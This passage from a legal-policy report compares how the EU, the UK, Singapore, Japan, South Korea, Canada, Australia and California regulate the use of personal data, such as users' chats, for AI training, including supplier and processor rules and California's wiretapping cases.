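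The EU is now narrowing that route. A draft definition from May 2026, described by Barczentewicz, requires research to be autonomous and independent, follow recognised methods and produce verifiable and transparent results. Under the preamble in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), research may have commercial aims, but authorities should judge an activity by its objective characteristics and not only by what the firm calls it. A laboratory that publishes a study of how models memorise text could meet this standard, but a team that adds last month's chats to an unpublished training set would struggle to do so.

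By contrast, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, defines scientific research broadly, as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or not. This includes technological development that meets the same test. The House of Lords voted to require that the research also serve the public interest, partly out of concern about AI companies, but the government had that requirement removed in the Commons. Parliament therefore knew about large-scale AI training when it chose this wording, unlike Virginia's legislators in 2021.

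Not all training counts as research under the act, because "scientific" excludes at least some routine product work. The argument in Virginia about experiments and production runs will arise here too. Researchers must also use data that do not identify people wherever such data would be enough, and must avoid causing substantial damage or distress. If a researcher relies on the research exception for sensitive data, an older British statute still requires the research to be in the public interest, a test the government removed from the general definition. The firm with the headache chat therefore still faces that test.

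Oversight also suffers because people may not learn that their data is being reused. Under the 2025 act, a firm that reuses data for research need not notify each person if this would take disproportionate effort. The EU is considering a similar rule. The preamble to the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) would have firms inform people indirectly in such cases, for instance by publishing the information. A public notice is better than none, but few users will read one about data they gave a company years earlier.

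The British act also created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests that need no balancing test, such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. AI training is not on the list. Ministers can add entries by regulation with Parliament's approval, so a future government could add AI training without a new act.

### Article 88c and the sensitive-data exception

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would state that firms may rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop and operate AI. Firms would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the safeguards they would have to demonstrate: data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object.

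The word "unconditional" in the Commission's version would have changed the law by letting users refuse training without explaining why. Article 21 ordinarily requires people who object to processing based on legitimate interests to give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the firm can reject the objection if it has compelling reasons.

Under the Commission's preamble, a firm weighing its interest against people's rights would have to consider whether the processing benefits the person and society. One example in the preamble was processing meant to ensure "accurate and safe outputs for a beneficial use", a description nearly every developer could apply to its training. The firm would also have to consider what people expect, whether it respected a website's signals against using its content for AI, and how well it prevented the model from repeating personal data.

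A companion provision, Article 9(2)(k), would cover sensitive data that end up in training sets. The firm would first have to try to avoid collecting them. If it found some anyway, it would have to delete them or, if deletion took disproportionate effort, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), a privacy professional's analysis, explains that the provision is needed because anyone who gathers data on a large scale will collect sensitive information without meaning to, so a strict reading of the current ban would make large-scale training permanently unlawful.

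### Rejection and return

In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported Article 88c if it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Agence Europe also reported that the Council, which represents the member states, explicitly opposed the article in April.

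By May 21 the Council had moved much of the article's substance into the preamble, which guides interpretation but does not bind as an article does. The new passage, which MLex listed among the main additions to the text, stated that developing and deploying AI "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest", where appropriate. The Council had dropped the unconditional right to object and the extra transparency. Barczentewicz described the result as the collapse of a bargain, since developers had lost their clear legal basis and the public had lost the stronger right offered in return.

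Some governments, unlike the critics, objected that the revised text did too little to loosen the rules. Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text (P2B, GDPR, e-privacy/cookies, cyber)* (2026) that without Article 88c, and with a narrower exception for sensitive data, it was "difficult to see any real simplification" for AI.

Ireland took over the Council presidency in July and revived the article as Article 88bis. In September, ETUCE, a European federation of teachers' unions, objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that a leaked draft had removed the Commission's protections on children, data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. The presidency then added a reference to Article 21. Several governments had lobbied for it, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training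 und Co* (2026).

Ambassadors failed to agree on October 7 but adopted a negotiating position on October 21 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), so the Council's rejection lasted about six months. The October text restores the developers' half of the original bargain, a legal basis named in an article, but gives users only the ordinary right to object.

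Commentators disagree over how much that right adds. Cornelißen, in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), reads the text as giving people a right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis, which would slightly extend current law. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that the reference adds nothing because Article 21 would apply anyway. That is correct for training that rests on legitimate interests, which is most of the training developers do.

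*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Austria, Estonia and Germany voted against the position, but noyb writes that the Council approved the change with Germany's support. The two accounts conflict less about Germany's view of AI. Germany's reported objections concerned trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, while Estonia had objected to the AI provision itself. In September, noyb's *KI* (2026) had published German proposals that would have further weakened people's rights against AI developers, including their rights to information and correction.

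### The arguments over Article 88c

Supporters mainly argue that the article would provide legal certainty. The Brussels regulation think tank CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) counts it as a gain because doubt about the legal basis has held back AI development in Europe. The article would confirm that firms do not need consent for large-scale training. Barczentewicz adds that legislators, not the regulators who enforce the law, should settle the questions that the Board deliberately left open.

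noyb claims that the Council's text would make AI processing automatically lawful and let companies use decades of stored data with almost no limits. That overstates it. Cornelißen points out that the balancing test remains, because the new article relies on the existing basis in Article 6. ztfr.eu makes the same point about the Commission's version and concludes that it "clarifies, but it does not transform". Firms would still have to deal with the fact that most people do not expect their data to train a model.

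ETUCE makes a better version of the objection. It accepts that the balancing test would still apply, but argues that an article recognising AI development as a legitimate interest would create a presumption that such development is valuable and so tilt the test in its favour. This is plausible, because regulators and judges who must weigh vague interests look for guidance. The Cologne court relied on a non-binding opinion, and regulators and judges would probably give more weight to an article in the GDPR itself.

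The article can give developers real certainty only by making the balancing test easier to pass, which is what critics fear. If it leaves the test unchanged, developers will face nearly the same uncertainty as now. The Commission's unconditional right to object was a sensible answer because it gave users something definite in exchange, though it would have worked best for people who objected before training began.

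Several governments raised a different objection, Ströbele Romero reports. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out a technology, while Spain wanted firms to keep having to justify any use of real data. A technology-neutral law goes out of date more slowly, but companies and regulators must then argue about AI training under rules that mention neither models nor training sets.

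People also disagree about who would benefit. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes a statement by Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister for European affairs, that the measures would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation. noyb expects the largest American companies to gain most, because they already hold the most data on Europeans and have the money to use it. noyb is probably right about who would gain most, because permission to reuse stored data is more useful to firms that hold more data, though smaller European developers would gain something too.

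### What the Council's text would mean for sensitive and pseudonymised data

The Council kept the exception for sensitive data throughout but tightened it. It would cover only data that are in the training set "incidentally and residually". A firm that found such data would have to delete them unless deletion was impossible or took manifestly disproportionate effort, and it would have to document its safeguards and monitor whether they worked. ztfr.eu calls this a clear improvement but notes that nobody has defined "disproportionate effort" or explained how to erase a fact from a trained model.

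The May text also excludes sensitive data that a firm collects through prompts while people use its system. If that exclusion survives the negotiations, the new exception will not cover the headache chat. The exception would help a developer that accidentally copied a health forum while gathering text from the web. A developer that deliberately trains on its users' conversations, knowing that many discuss illness, would still have to get explicit consent, find another exception or filter those conversations out.

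Another change in the package could matter more than Article 88bis. The Commission wanted information to count as personal data only for an organisation that could realistically identify the person. The Council kept the existing definition, but its October text adds an article on pseudonymised data, meaning data in which a firm has replaced names and similar details with substitutes. Cornelißen explains that such data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people it describes. A developer that bought pseudonymised chats might then need no legal basis to train on them, because the GDPR would not apply to its use of them.

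The Court of Justice has already moved in this direction, so the article would partly confirm existing law. A supplier that processes data on another firm's behalf would still be under the GDPR, and the data would become personal again if the developer passed them to someone who could identify the people. Free text is also hard to pseudonymise, because a conversation about symptoms, a job and a family can identify its author without a name. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in March in its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) that if the same data are personal for one company and not for another, firms will have to reclassify datasets repeatedly, and that large companies will cope best with the resulting disputes.

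### The file in December 2026

None of this is law yet, so firms still have to use the existing tests. The Council can negotiate only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, which Parliament plans to do in February 2027. The separate part of the package that amends the EU's AI Act has been in force since July.

The two members of Parliament who lead the work disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects compromises on data protection and doubts that weakening it would make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets firms use data. Ströbele Romero reports that they had more than 1,500 amendments to work through in October.

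## Which other countries have written the exemption into law?

Singapore has had an express exception for business improvement since 2021, and Japan and South Korea passed exceptions for AI development in the summer of 2026. A Canadian bill that would have created an exception lapsed in January 2025. Australia has no exception for improvement and relies on a general test of what the individual would reasonably expect.

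### Singapore's business improvement exception

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act normally requires consent before an organisation collects, uses or discloses personal data. Consent was the central requirement, as FPF (2022) describes it, until amendments enacted in 2020 added several alternatives. One of them, the business improvement exception, lets an organisation use personal data that it collected lawfully, without consent, for any of four purposes:

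- improving existing goods or services, or developing new ones
- improving the methods or processes of its operations, or developing new ones
- learning about the behaviour and preferences of individuals
- identifying goods or services that may suit individuals, or personalising them

Singapore's wording settles some questions that Virginia's leaves open. A developer there doesn't have to argue that a production training run is "internal research", because developing a new service qualifies for the exemption. A general model that the developer sells to banks is also a new service, so on the wording alone, even the widest meaning of "improve" qualifies.

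Two conditions narrow the exception. The organisation must be unable to reasonably achieve its purpose without individually identifiable data, and a reasonable person must consider the use appropriate in the circumstances. The second condition matters most for the headache chat, because Singapore's act has no separate category for health data. A reasonable person might accept the company using the chat to make its medical answers safer, but object to the company putting it into a model for insurers. As with Maryland's test, a firm can't satisfy this condition by rewriting its privacy policy.

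The exception also covers sharing between departments of a company and between related companies in a group. Related companies must have a contract, another agreement or binding corporate rules that require the recipient to protect the data. A group that owns both a chatbot and an online pharmacy could pool its customers' data to develop a product if it met the two conditions, but it could not use the exception to sell the chats to an unrelated developer.

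Users can withdraw consent, but the exception does not depend on consent, so withdrawing it does not stop the training. The act also gives people no general right to have their data deleted, and no regulator has to approve the use in advance.

### How Singapore's regulator applies the exception to AI

On March 1, 2024, Singapore's regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), issued *Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in AI Recommendation and Decision*, which explains how the exception applies to AI. Its examples include recommendation engines on social media, systems that assign jobs to platform workers, and AI that adds new features to a product. The exception can also cover testing a model and checking it for bias, which Connecticut's legislators dealt with in a separate provision.

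The PDPC interprets the first condition generously in its guidelines. A firm may consider whether alternatives to personal data are cost-effective as well as technically possible. The PDPC says they may not be when personal data make up a small part of a larger dataset and anonymising them would take disproportionate effort. This fairly describes most text used to train language models. Firms may also consider common industry practice, so as more developers train on identifiable chats, it becomes easier for others to justify doing the same.

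Most of the safeguards in the guidelines are recommendations. The PDPC encourages firms to minimise and pseudonymise the data, to record internally why they chose personal over anonymised data, and to have senior managers make that decision. These records would help an investigator, but users never see them.

A separate research exception covers work to advance science and engineering "without a product development roadmap". The research must have a clear public benefit, and the firm may not use the results to make decisions that affect the individual. Unrelated companies can use this exception to share data for joint research if asking for consent would be impracticable. A developer that plans to sell its next model has such a roadmap, so it would normally have to use the business improvement exception and keep the data within its group.

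The guidelines are less certain to help the developer of a chatbot. They do not bind the PDPC or anyone else, and Data Protection Report's *Singapore releases new guidelines on the use of personal data in AI* (2024) notes that they do not discuss generative AI. The statute does not exclude generative AI, so the exception can apply to language models, but a developer has to apply reasoning about recommendation engines to a system that may repeat its training text to strangers. That difference should matter under the reasonable person test.

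### Japan's exception for "statistical creation"

Japan already lets a company do much of what Singapore's exception allows. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) explains that, under the Act, a company generally does not need consent to collect and use personal information if it specifies its purpose and notifies the individual. It needs consent to change that purpose, acquire sensitive information, give personal data to third parties or send it abroad. A chatbot company that named model training as a purpose from the start can therefore train on most of its own users' chats.

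On July 10, 2026, Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed an amendment that creates an exception to the consent requirement for "statistical creation", which includes training AI. The amendment matters mainly for data that somebody else holds or has published. The lawyer Masayuki Watanabe, who goes through the act article by article in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (渡邉, 2026), distinguishes two routes. A company may collect sensitive information that is already public, such as an illness that someone mentioned in a newspaper interview. An organisation may also give personal data to another that will use them only for statistical creation, whether or not the data are public.

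The government confirmed in the Diet that the second route covers unpublished medical histories with names attached. A clinic could therefore give a developer its patients' records without asking the patients. The clinic would not always have to remove names first, but handing over names that are plainly unnecessary and easy to remove would be unlawful. The health ministry also said that the exception does not automatically lift doctors' duty of confidentiality.

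Under Japan's exception, statistical creation means extracting trends or characteristics from a large body of information, and the output must not be information about an individual. According to Watanabe, pre-training a general model can qualify, scoring job applicants cannot, and fine-tuning a model on one person's preferences may not. Singapore's exception expressly covers personalisation, which Japan's excludes. A Japanese developer may therefore find it easier to justify training a general model than building a feature that remembers one user's health complaints.

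Nakazaki, in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, stresses that the new concept does not allow unrestricted use of data. The exception limits the purposes for which data can be used, but it covers a very wide range of data. Adnkronos' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) reports that it extends to criminal records, race and medical history, and that four opposition parties rejected the bill because they feared it could disadvantage the public. The upper house committee voted down an amendment that would have excluded sensitive information from the exception.

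An expert witness told the Diet that training a foundation model does not anonymise the data, because others may be able to recover personal information from the model. The government replied that the law requires developers to process data until the data no longer relate to individuals, and that this makes the risk of re-identification extremely low. This is a good answer for a table of disease rates but a weaker one for a language model, which can retain unusual passages word for word. The government also said that a developer that took reasonable technical measures would not automatically break the law if some link to individuals remained.

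Critics also objected that the new exception is open to any company, while Japan's existing statute on medical data admits only certified businesses. The government answered that requiring certification would defeat the purpose of making data easier to use. It also declined to require advance review or outside audits, partly because no general technique can prove that everything a model learned about a person has been removed.

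The provider and the recipient must agree in writing that the transfer relies on the exception, and the recipient generally may not pass the data on. Each must also publish who it is and what the statistical creation involves, and the recipient must keep its notice up to date for as long as it handles the data. A patient who knows where to look could find out about a transfer from these notices, but has no general right to refuse it. Under-16s gain a broader right to make companies stop using their data, with some exceptions.

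A company that breaks these rules may have to pay a surcharge, the first financial penalty the regulator has been able to impose directly. According to A&O Shearman, the surcharge applies only if the company received money or something else of value for the violation and failed to take reasonable care, more than 1,000 people were affected, and the harm was significant. The amount corresponds to what the company received. The surcharge is therefore a weaker deterrent for a developer that trains outside its published purpose than for a broker that sells records, because the developer may have received no payment that anyone can trace to the violation.

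The exception and the surcharges will take effect on a date the government has not yet set, no later than mid-July 2028. MLex reported in July that the regulator was preparing detailed safeguards and a campaign to build public confidence after an unusually contentious debate.

### South Korea's case-by-case approval

South Korea's National Assembly passed an amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act on August 20, 2026. It will allow a firm to develop AI with personal information it has lawfully collected, beyond the original purpose and without fresh consent, if the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), approves. The EU's proposed Article 88c would instead leave the first assessment to the developer.

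According to the law firm BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), an applicant must show that development would be difficult with anonymised or pseudonymised data and that its safeguards meet government standards. It must also show that its purpose includes the public interest, the protection of individuals or a social benefit, and that the risk of unfairly infringing anyone's interests is clearly low.

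The regulator's own summary describes a looser test. In the unofficial English translation of PIPC's press release, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), an "or" joins the difficulty of using anonymised data to the public interest, which would let a purely commercial project qualify on the first ground alone. BKL and Min's *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* (2026) both say that a project must meet all the requirements. Their reading is more reliable, because BKL follows the articles of the act and the press release only paraphrases them.

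"Social benefit" is still a broad term. BKL advises companies to cite benefits such as user protection, accessibility or safer services rather than rely on technical improvement or efficiency. Almost any chatbot developer could cite such benefits. The requirement of manifestly low risk will probably determine the outcome of more applications, and it would be a serious obstacle to using conversations about illness.

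Approval exempts a firm from only part of the act. The PIPC decides in each case which provisions to waive, and these can include the restrictions on sensitive information. South Korean law also gives people a general right to ask a firm to suspend processing of their data. BKL does not list this right among the provisions that can be waived, so it may still apply, but the amendment adds no right to refuse the use of one's data for training.

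The public will learn more than in Singapore. The firm must describe the use in its privacy policy, and the PIPC must publish the applicant's identity, the main points it reviewed and a summary of any risk assessment. The PIPC must also check periodically that the firm still meets the conditions, and stop the processing if it doesn't. In 2024, by contrast, Brazil's regulator ordered Meta to stop training on users' posts only after the company had changed its policy.

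Min objects that the act moves trust from accountable firms to a regulator with no obvious supervisor. The PIPC has reason to be lenient, since its chairperson justified the amendment partly on grounds of national competitiveness. But in most countries the developer decides in private whether its own use of data is allowed, and a published decision at least gives critics something specific to contest. The simplified procedure for technologies similar to ones the PIPC has already reviewed is a greater danger, because one lenient approval could lead to many others.

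The law takes effect on March 9, 2027. On November 23 the PIPC published a draft decree that would require firms to name a person responsible for the data and destroy the data when it is no longer needed, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo's *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야* (2026). Developers of riskier technologies would also have to assess the risks beforehand and strictly control access, Segye Ilbo reported the next day.

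### Canada's lapsed bill and Australia's expectations test

Canada's Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, would have let an organisation use personal information for internal research, analysis and development without the individual's knowledge or consent, provided it de-identified the information first. In Singapore, by contrast, a firm qualifies for the exemption only if de-identified data would not serve its purpose.

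The limit was weaker than it sounds because the bill counted information as de-identified once nobody could directly identify the individual from it, even if some risk of identification remained. A developer could have removed the name and email address from the headache chat and trained on the rest. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so the older federal act, which generally requires consent, stayed in place.

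Australia's Privacy Act lets an organisation use personal information for a secondary purpose without consent if the individual would reasonably expect it and the purpose is related to the original one. For sensitive information, including health information, the two purposes must be directly related. Using the headache chat to fix the fault that crashed it would meet this test, but using it to train a general model very probably would not, because answering one person's medical question is not directly related to building a product for banks.

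Ordinary chats are harder to classify, because more users now know that chatbot companies train on conversations. In its October 2024 guidance on generative AI, the Australian regulator advised developers to seek consent or offer a meaningful, informed opt-out if they could not clearly establish that users would expect the use and that it was related to the purpose for which the data was collected. A test based on expectations is weak here because people may expect a notorious practice without ever having accepted it.

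### The five approaches compared

| | Singapore | Japan | South Korea | Canada (lapsed bill) | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Passed, starts by July 2028 | Passed, starts March 2027 | Lapsed | In force |
| Whose data | The firm's own customers and its group's | People whose data another organisation holds or who appear in public sources | People whose data the firm lawfully collected | People whose data the firm holds | People whose data the firm holds |
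| Identifiable data | Yes, if the purpose needs them | Yes, but the output must not concern individuals | Yes, if altered data would make development difficult | No | Yes |
| Same service or any product | Any, existing or new | Any model that learns only general patterns | Any AI with a public or social benefit | Any internal research and development | Only purposes related to the original one |
| Notice | General policies | Published by both provider and recipient | Privacy policy and the regulator's summary | No individual notice | Privacy policy, which also affects expectations |
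| Right to refuse | None under the exception | No general right for adults | No new right | None under the exception | No general right, though the regulator advises an opt-out in doubtful cases |
| Regulator's approval | No | No | Yes | No | No |

### Does the exemption affect where developers train?

A developer gains less by moving its computers abroad than the table might suggest, because privacy law mostly depends on where the users are and where the service is offered. Japan's act covers foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan in order to serve them, as PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) notes, and the GDPR has a similar reach. Singapore's exception does not remove German users' rights when a developer trains on their chats in a Singapore data centre. The developer may also have obligations under Singapore's act, which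 defines "organisation" to include companies formed or resident abroad (Singapore Statutes Online, *Personal Data Protection*).

Which country suits a developer best depends mainly on whose data it wants to use. Singapore's rules are the most convenient for using its own users' chats, but the country has only about six million people. Japan will be more attractive to a developer that needs hospital records or other data it could not collect itself. South Korea will suit a firm that wants official approval before an expensive project and can tolerate publicity and delay. Once trained, the model can be sold almost anywhere, so a permissive rule in one country can affect products elsewhere.

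There is no public evidence that any major developer has chosen a country to train in because of one of these exceptions. Japan's and South Korea's could not have influenced past decisions much, since neither is in force. Singapore's has existed for long enough to do so, but a company that builds there may have chosen it for its electricity, staff, customers or taxes, and we can't tell which from location alone. Better evidence would be a developer that trained on the chats of users in Singapore but not those of users elsewhere, and gave the exception as its reason. Lawmakers in Japan and South Korea have nonetheless acted on the belief that looser data rules will help their countries compete.

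## May a supplier train on its business customers' data?

When a clinic buys a chatbot for its patients, the developer holds a patient's chat about headaches as the clinic's processor. If the developer uses that chat to improve its model, the clinic may get a slightly better chatbot, but the developer gets a better product to sell to all its other clients.

European law treats training on business customers' data as the supplier's own purpose, so the supplier needs its own legal basis. California's privacy regulations let a supplier do much of this training without asking the customer. But under a 1967 California wiretapping statute, the same supplier can count as an eavesdropper, and plaintiffs have used contract clauses that let suppliers use data to improve their services as evidence.

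### Article 28 of the GDPR

Article 28 requires documented instructions from the controller and a contract that sets out the nature, purpose and duration of the processing and the types of data involved. In an early comparison, the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner considered these requirements much more detailed than California's.

Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the rules by setting its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing. The developer would then need a legal basis for the training and would have to inform patients who may never have heard of it. The clinic would need to justify giving the developer data for something other than answering its patients. For chats about illness, both would also need an exception to the ban on processing health data.

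Some suppliers try to avoid this with contracts that "instruct" them to improve their services. That wording isn't enough, because regulators look at who actually decides how and why to use the data. If a clinic pays a supplier to adapt a model to its own patients' questions, and only the clinic uses the result, the supplier is still a processor. If every client signs the same standard clause and the supplier decides what to train and when, the supplier is using the data for its own purpose.

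A client can let a supplier reuse its data, within limits. In guidance from January 2022, the French regulator, CNIL, accepted that a processor may reuse data for its own purposes if the controller first checks that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, then authorises the reuse in writing. Blanket permission for future uses would not be enough. CNIL thought that improving a cloud service might pass the compatibility check with safeguards such as anonymisation.

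### School Chromebooks in Denmark

Denmark's regulator, Datatilsynet, applied these rules to schools that use Google's Chromebook laptops and its Workspace software. The case began when a parent, Jesper Graugaard, complained that his children's school was sending their data to Google, according to TechSpot's *Denmark authorities want schools to stop sending student data to Google*. Datatilsynet first investigated the municipality of Helsingør and temporarily banned the products from its schools in 2022. In January 2024 it issued an order covering 53 municipalities, the education site downes.ca reported.

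According to the IAPP's summary of the ruling, Datatilsynet allowed schools to pass pupils' data to Google to provide the service, improve its security and support communication. It did not allow them to pass on data to help Google maintain and improve its products or measure how new Chrome functions performed. The regulator therefore distinguished security improvements from product development, though suppliers' contracts often put both in the same sentence.

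According to the compliance company ComplyCloud, the reasoning was that a processor that uses personal data to improve its own applications becomes an independent controller. A public authority then needs a separate legal basis for handing over the data, because the new purpose goes beyond the public task for which it holds the data. For example, a town does not need to help develop Google's browser in order to run a school. A private clinic has somewhat more room because it can rely on legitimate interests for ordinary data, which a public authority carrying out its tasks cannot do.

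The municipalities had until March 1, 2024 to explain how they would comply and until August 1 to comply. They could stop the transfers, find a legal basis for them, or make sure Google stopped using the data for unauthorised purposes. Digital Watch's *Danish DPA restricts schools from sending student data to Google* noted that, in practice, compliance might mean blocking the products.

Iceland's regulator reached a similar result and fined municipalities. It fined Reykjanesbær €16,590 after finding that Google processed pupils' data for its own purposes as well as on the municipality's instructions, according to the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Icelandic SA*. It fined Kópavogur €19,907 after a similar finding, the EDPB reports.

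In both countries the regulators acted against the municipalities, although Google had chosen the purposes. This follows from the controller's duty to choose and supervise its processors, but it puts the burden on the organisation that knows less, since a school administrator can read Google's contract but can't inspect what Google does with the data.

### The European Commission's Microsoft 365 licence

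The EU institutions, a larger customer, had much the same problem. In 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warned that their licence left Microsoft too free to decide how it would use their data. In 2021 the EDPS opened an investigation into the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, a package of office software.

The EDPS's *Decision on the investigation into the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365* (2024), adopted on March 8, concerned purpose limitation, international transfers and unauthorised disclosures. The Commission had not specified clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect or for what purposes. If a contract does not state the purposes precisely, for example because it gives only a vague permission to improve services, nobody can tell whether the supplier has exceeded them.

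In *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* (Wiewiórowski, 2025), the head of the EDPS acknowledged amendments to the licence's data protection terms and closed the case on July 11, 2025. The Commission now explicitly specifies the types of data and the purposes for processing it, according to a copy of the announcement in Ísland.is' *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025). Microsoft must process the data on documented instructions and only for those purposes.

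The outcome shows that a supplier can run a major cloud product under narrow terms if a customer insists. But the Commission took more than a year to negotiate those terms, even with the backing of a regulator's order and a contract that Microsoft badly wanted to keep. A clinic that buys a dozen licences will normally have to accept the standard terms.

### California's rule for service providers

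California's default is more permissive. A service provider may generally use personal information only for the business purposes in its contract, but section 7050(a)(3) of the state's privacy regulations, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *7050(a)(3)*, also lets the provider use the information internally to make the services that the business buys from it better. This applies even if the contract doesn't mention improvement, so a business that doesn't raise the issue has in effect agreed. The provider may not use the information to "perform services on behalf of another person".

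These two parts of the rule conflict when all clients share one model. Suppose a supermarket uses a developer's chatbot, and a shopper mentions three weeks of headaches while asking about painkillers. The developer adds the conversation to the training data for a model that also serves banks and airlines. Training improves the service the supermarket is buying, but it also benefits the banks and airlines.

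An example in the regulation helps the developer because it shows that a supplier can share what it learned from a client's data with other clients, though not the data itself. A company that sends marketing emails for a business may study how the recipients respond, improve its service and offer the improved service to everyone. It may not use that business's mailing list to send emails for somebody else.

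A language model may contain both general patterns from customers' data and the personal information itself. If it has only learned that people who ask about painkillers often need a warning about dosage, the training resembles studying email responses. If a bank's customer can get the model to repeat the shopper's message, the developer has used the shopper's information to serve the bank. California's legislature has recognised that an AI system can contain personal information. A developer that removes identifying details and tests whether its model repeats training text has a good argument that it complies with the rule. Training on raw conversations carries a real risk of breaking it.

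The exception is also limited to services that the supplier is providing to the business, so it would be hard to apply to a separate symptom checker that the supermarket never bought. California's statute restricts a service provider from combining personal information it receives from different clients, except as the regulations allow, and training a shared model normally combines that information. The email example suggests that some of this is allowed, but it doesn't mention combining clients' data.

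A supplier that breaks the rules may face action even if its client doesn't complain. The state attorney general could act directly against a service provider that breached its contract, even if the business did not want to enforce it, according to *Highlights From the Final CCPA Regulations* (Kagan, 2020), a lawyer's summary of an earlier version of the regulations. Kagan compares this with GDPR Article 28(10). A client can also forbid training in the contract, although suppliers may later propose wider terms, as Atlassian and GitHub have.

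### Health and school data in the United States

The California rule mostly doesn't cover the clinic's chats, because the state's privacy act exempts patient information covered by the federal health privacy law, HIPAA. Under HIPAA, the developer would be a "business associate", which may use patient information only as its contract and the law permit. The contract generally can't authorise a use that would be unlawful for the clinic.

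HIPAA lets a clinic's contract allow a supplier to use patient data for the supplier's own management and administration, and to combine several clients' data to analyse their health care operations. Training a product for sale fits neither purpose well. Suppliers usually get around this by de-identifying the data, which means either removing 18 kinds of identifiers or having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPAA doesn't restrict de-identified data. The supplier needs the clinic's permission to de-identify patient information for its own use, but a contract that gives this permission may allow training without mentioning it.

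The main federal statute for schools is FERPA, which protects education records. A school may share these records with a supplier without a parent's consent if the supplier does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school directly controls how the supplier uses the records. The supplier may use them only for the purpose for which the school shared them. FERPA has no general exception for improving the supplier's products.

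California's statute on online services for schools, in force since 2016, gives suppliers more freedom. It forbids them from selling pupils' information or using it for targeted advertising, but does not stop them from using it for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" their own service. Denmark's regulator refused Google almost exactly that permission. The California statute can't override FERPA, so a supplier that holds education records must comply with both.

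### When a supplier is an eavesdropper

The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) lets individuals sue, unlike the privacy acts in Virginia and Connecticut. Section 631 covers anyone who taps a telephone line, or who reads a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. It also covers anyone who uses information obtained this way or helps someone else obtain it, so a supplier's client can be liable as well.

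According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025), a successful plaintiff can recover at least $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. A class of 10,000 callers with one violation each could recover at least $50 million.

People who take part in a conversation can't eavesdrop on it, so CIPA exempts them. Two California cases define the exemption. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man secretly taped his own telephone call, and the court found no violation. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked a friend to listen in on her call with her former husband, and the state's Supreme Court held that the friend could be liable. Judges now have to decide whether a company's software supplier is more like the tape recorder in *Rogers* or the friend in *Ribas*.

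In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the federal court in northern California held that a software supplier was an extension of its customer, not a third party. Noom, a weight-loss company, used software from FullStory to replay what visitors did on its website. The court reasoned that FullStory stored the data for Noom to analyse, and that the plaintiffs had not alleged that FullStory used the data itself. Under this "extension test", a supplier becomes a third party when it uses the data for its own ends.

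The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that approach in *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* (2023). Florentino Javier had entered health details on a life insurance website, where software from ActiveProspect recorded his keystrokes. Judge Charles Breyer gave two reasons for treating ActiveProspect as a possible third party even if it never used the recording for its own purposes. First, Section 631 already punishes use in a separate clause, which would be largely redundant if unlawful reading also required use. Second, the court in *Ribas* had not considered what the friend meant to do with the information, because the harm came from having an unannounced listener.

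Under this "capability test", it is enough that the supplier could use the communication for another purpose. The judge still dismissed Javier's complaint because he had sued too late, but let him amend it.

The table compares how the tests treat a supplier under different arrangements.

| What the supplier can do with a call | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| It has no means of using the recording itself | Exempt | Exempt |
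| It has access, but the contract forbids its own use | Exempt | May be a third party |
| It may train if the client agrees, but has not done so | Exempt | May be a third party |
| It trains on calls under an improvement clause | Third party | Third party |

The capability test follows the statute's structure more closely, but it covers a very large number of suppliers, because almost any cloud company has some employee who could open a client's files. The extension test better identifies the suppliers that have a purpose of their own, but before suing, callers can rarely find out what a supplier does with a recording.

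### Google's call centres

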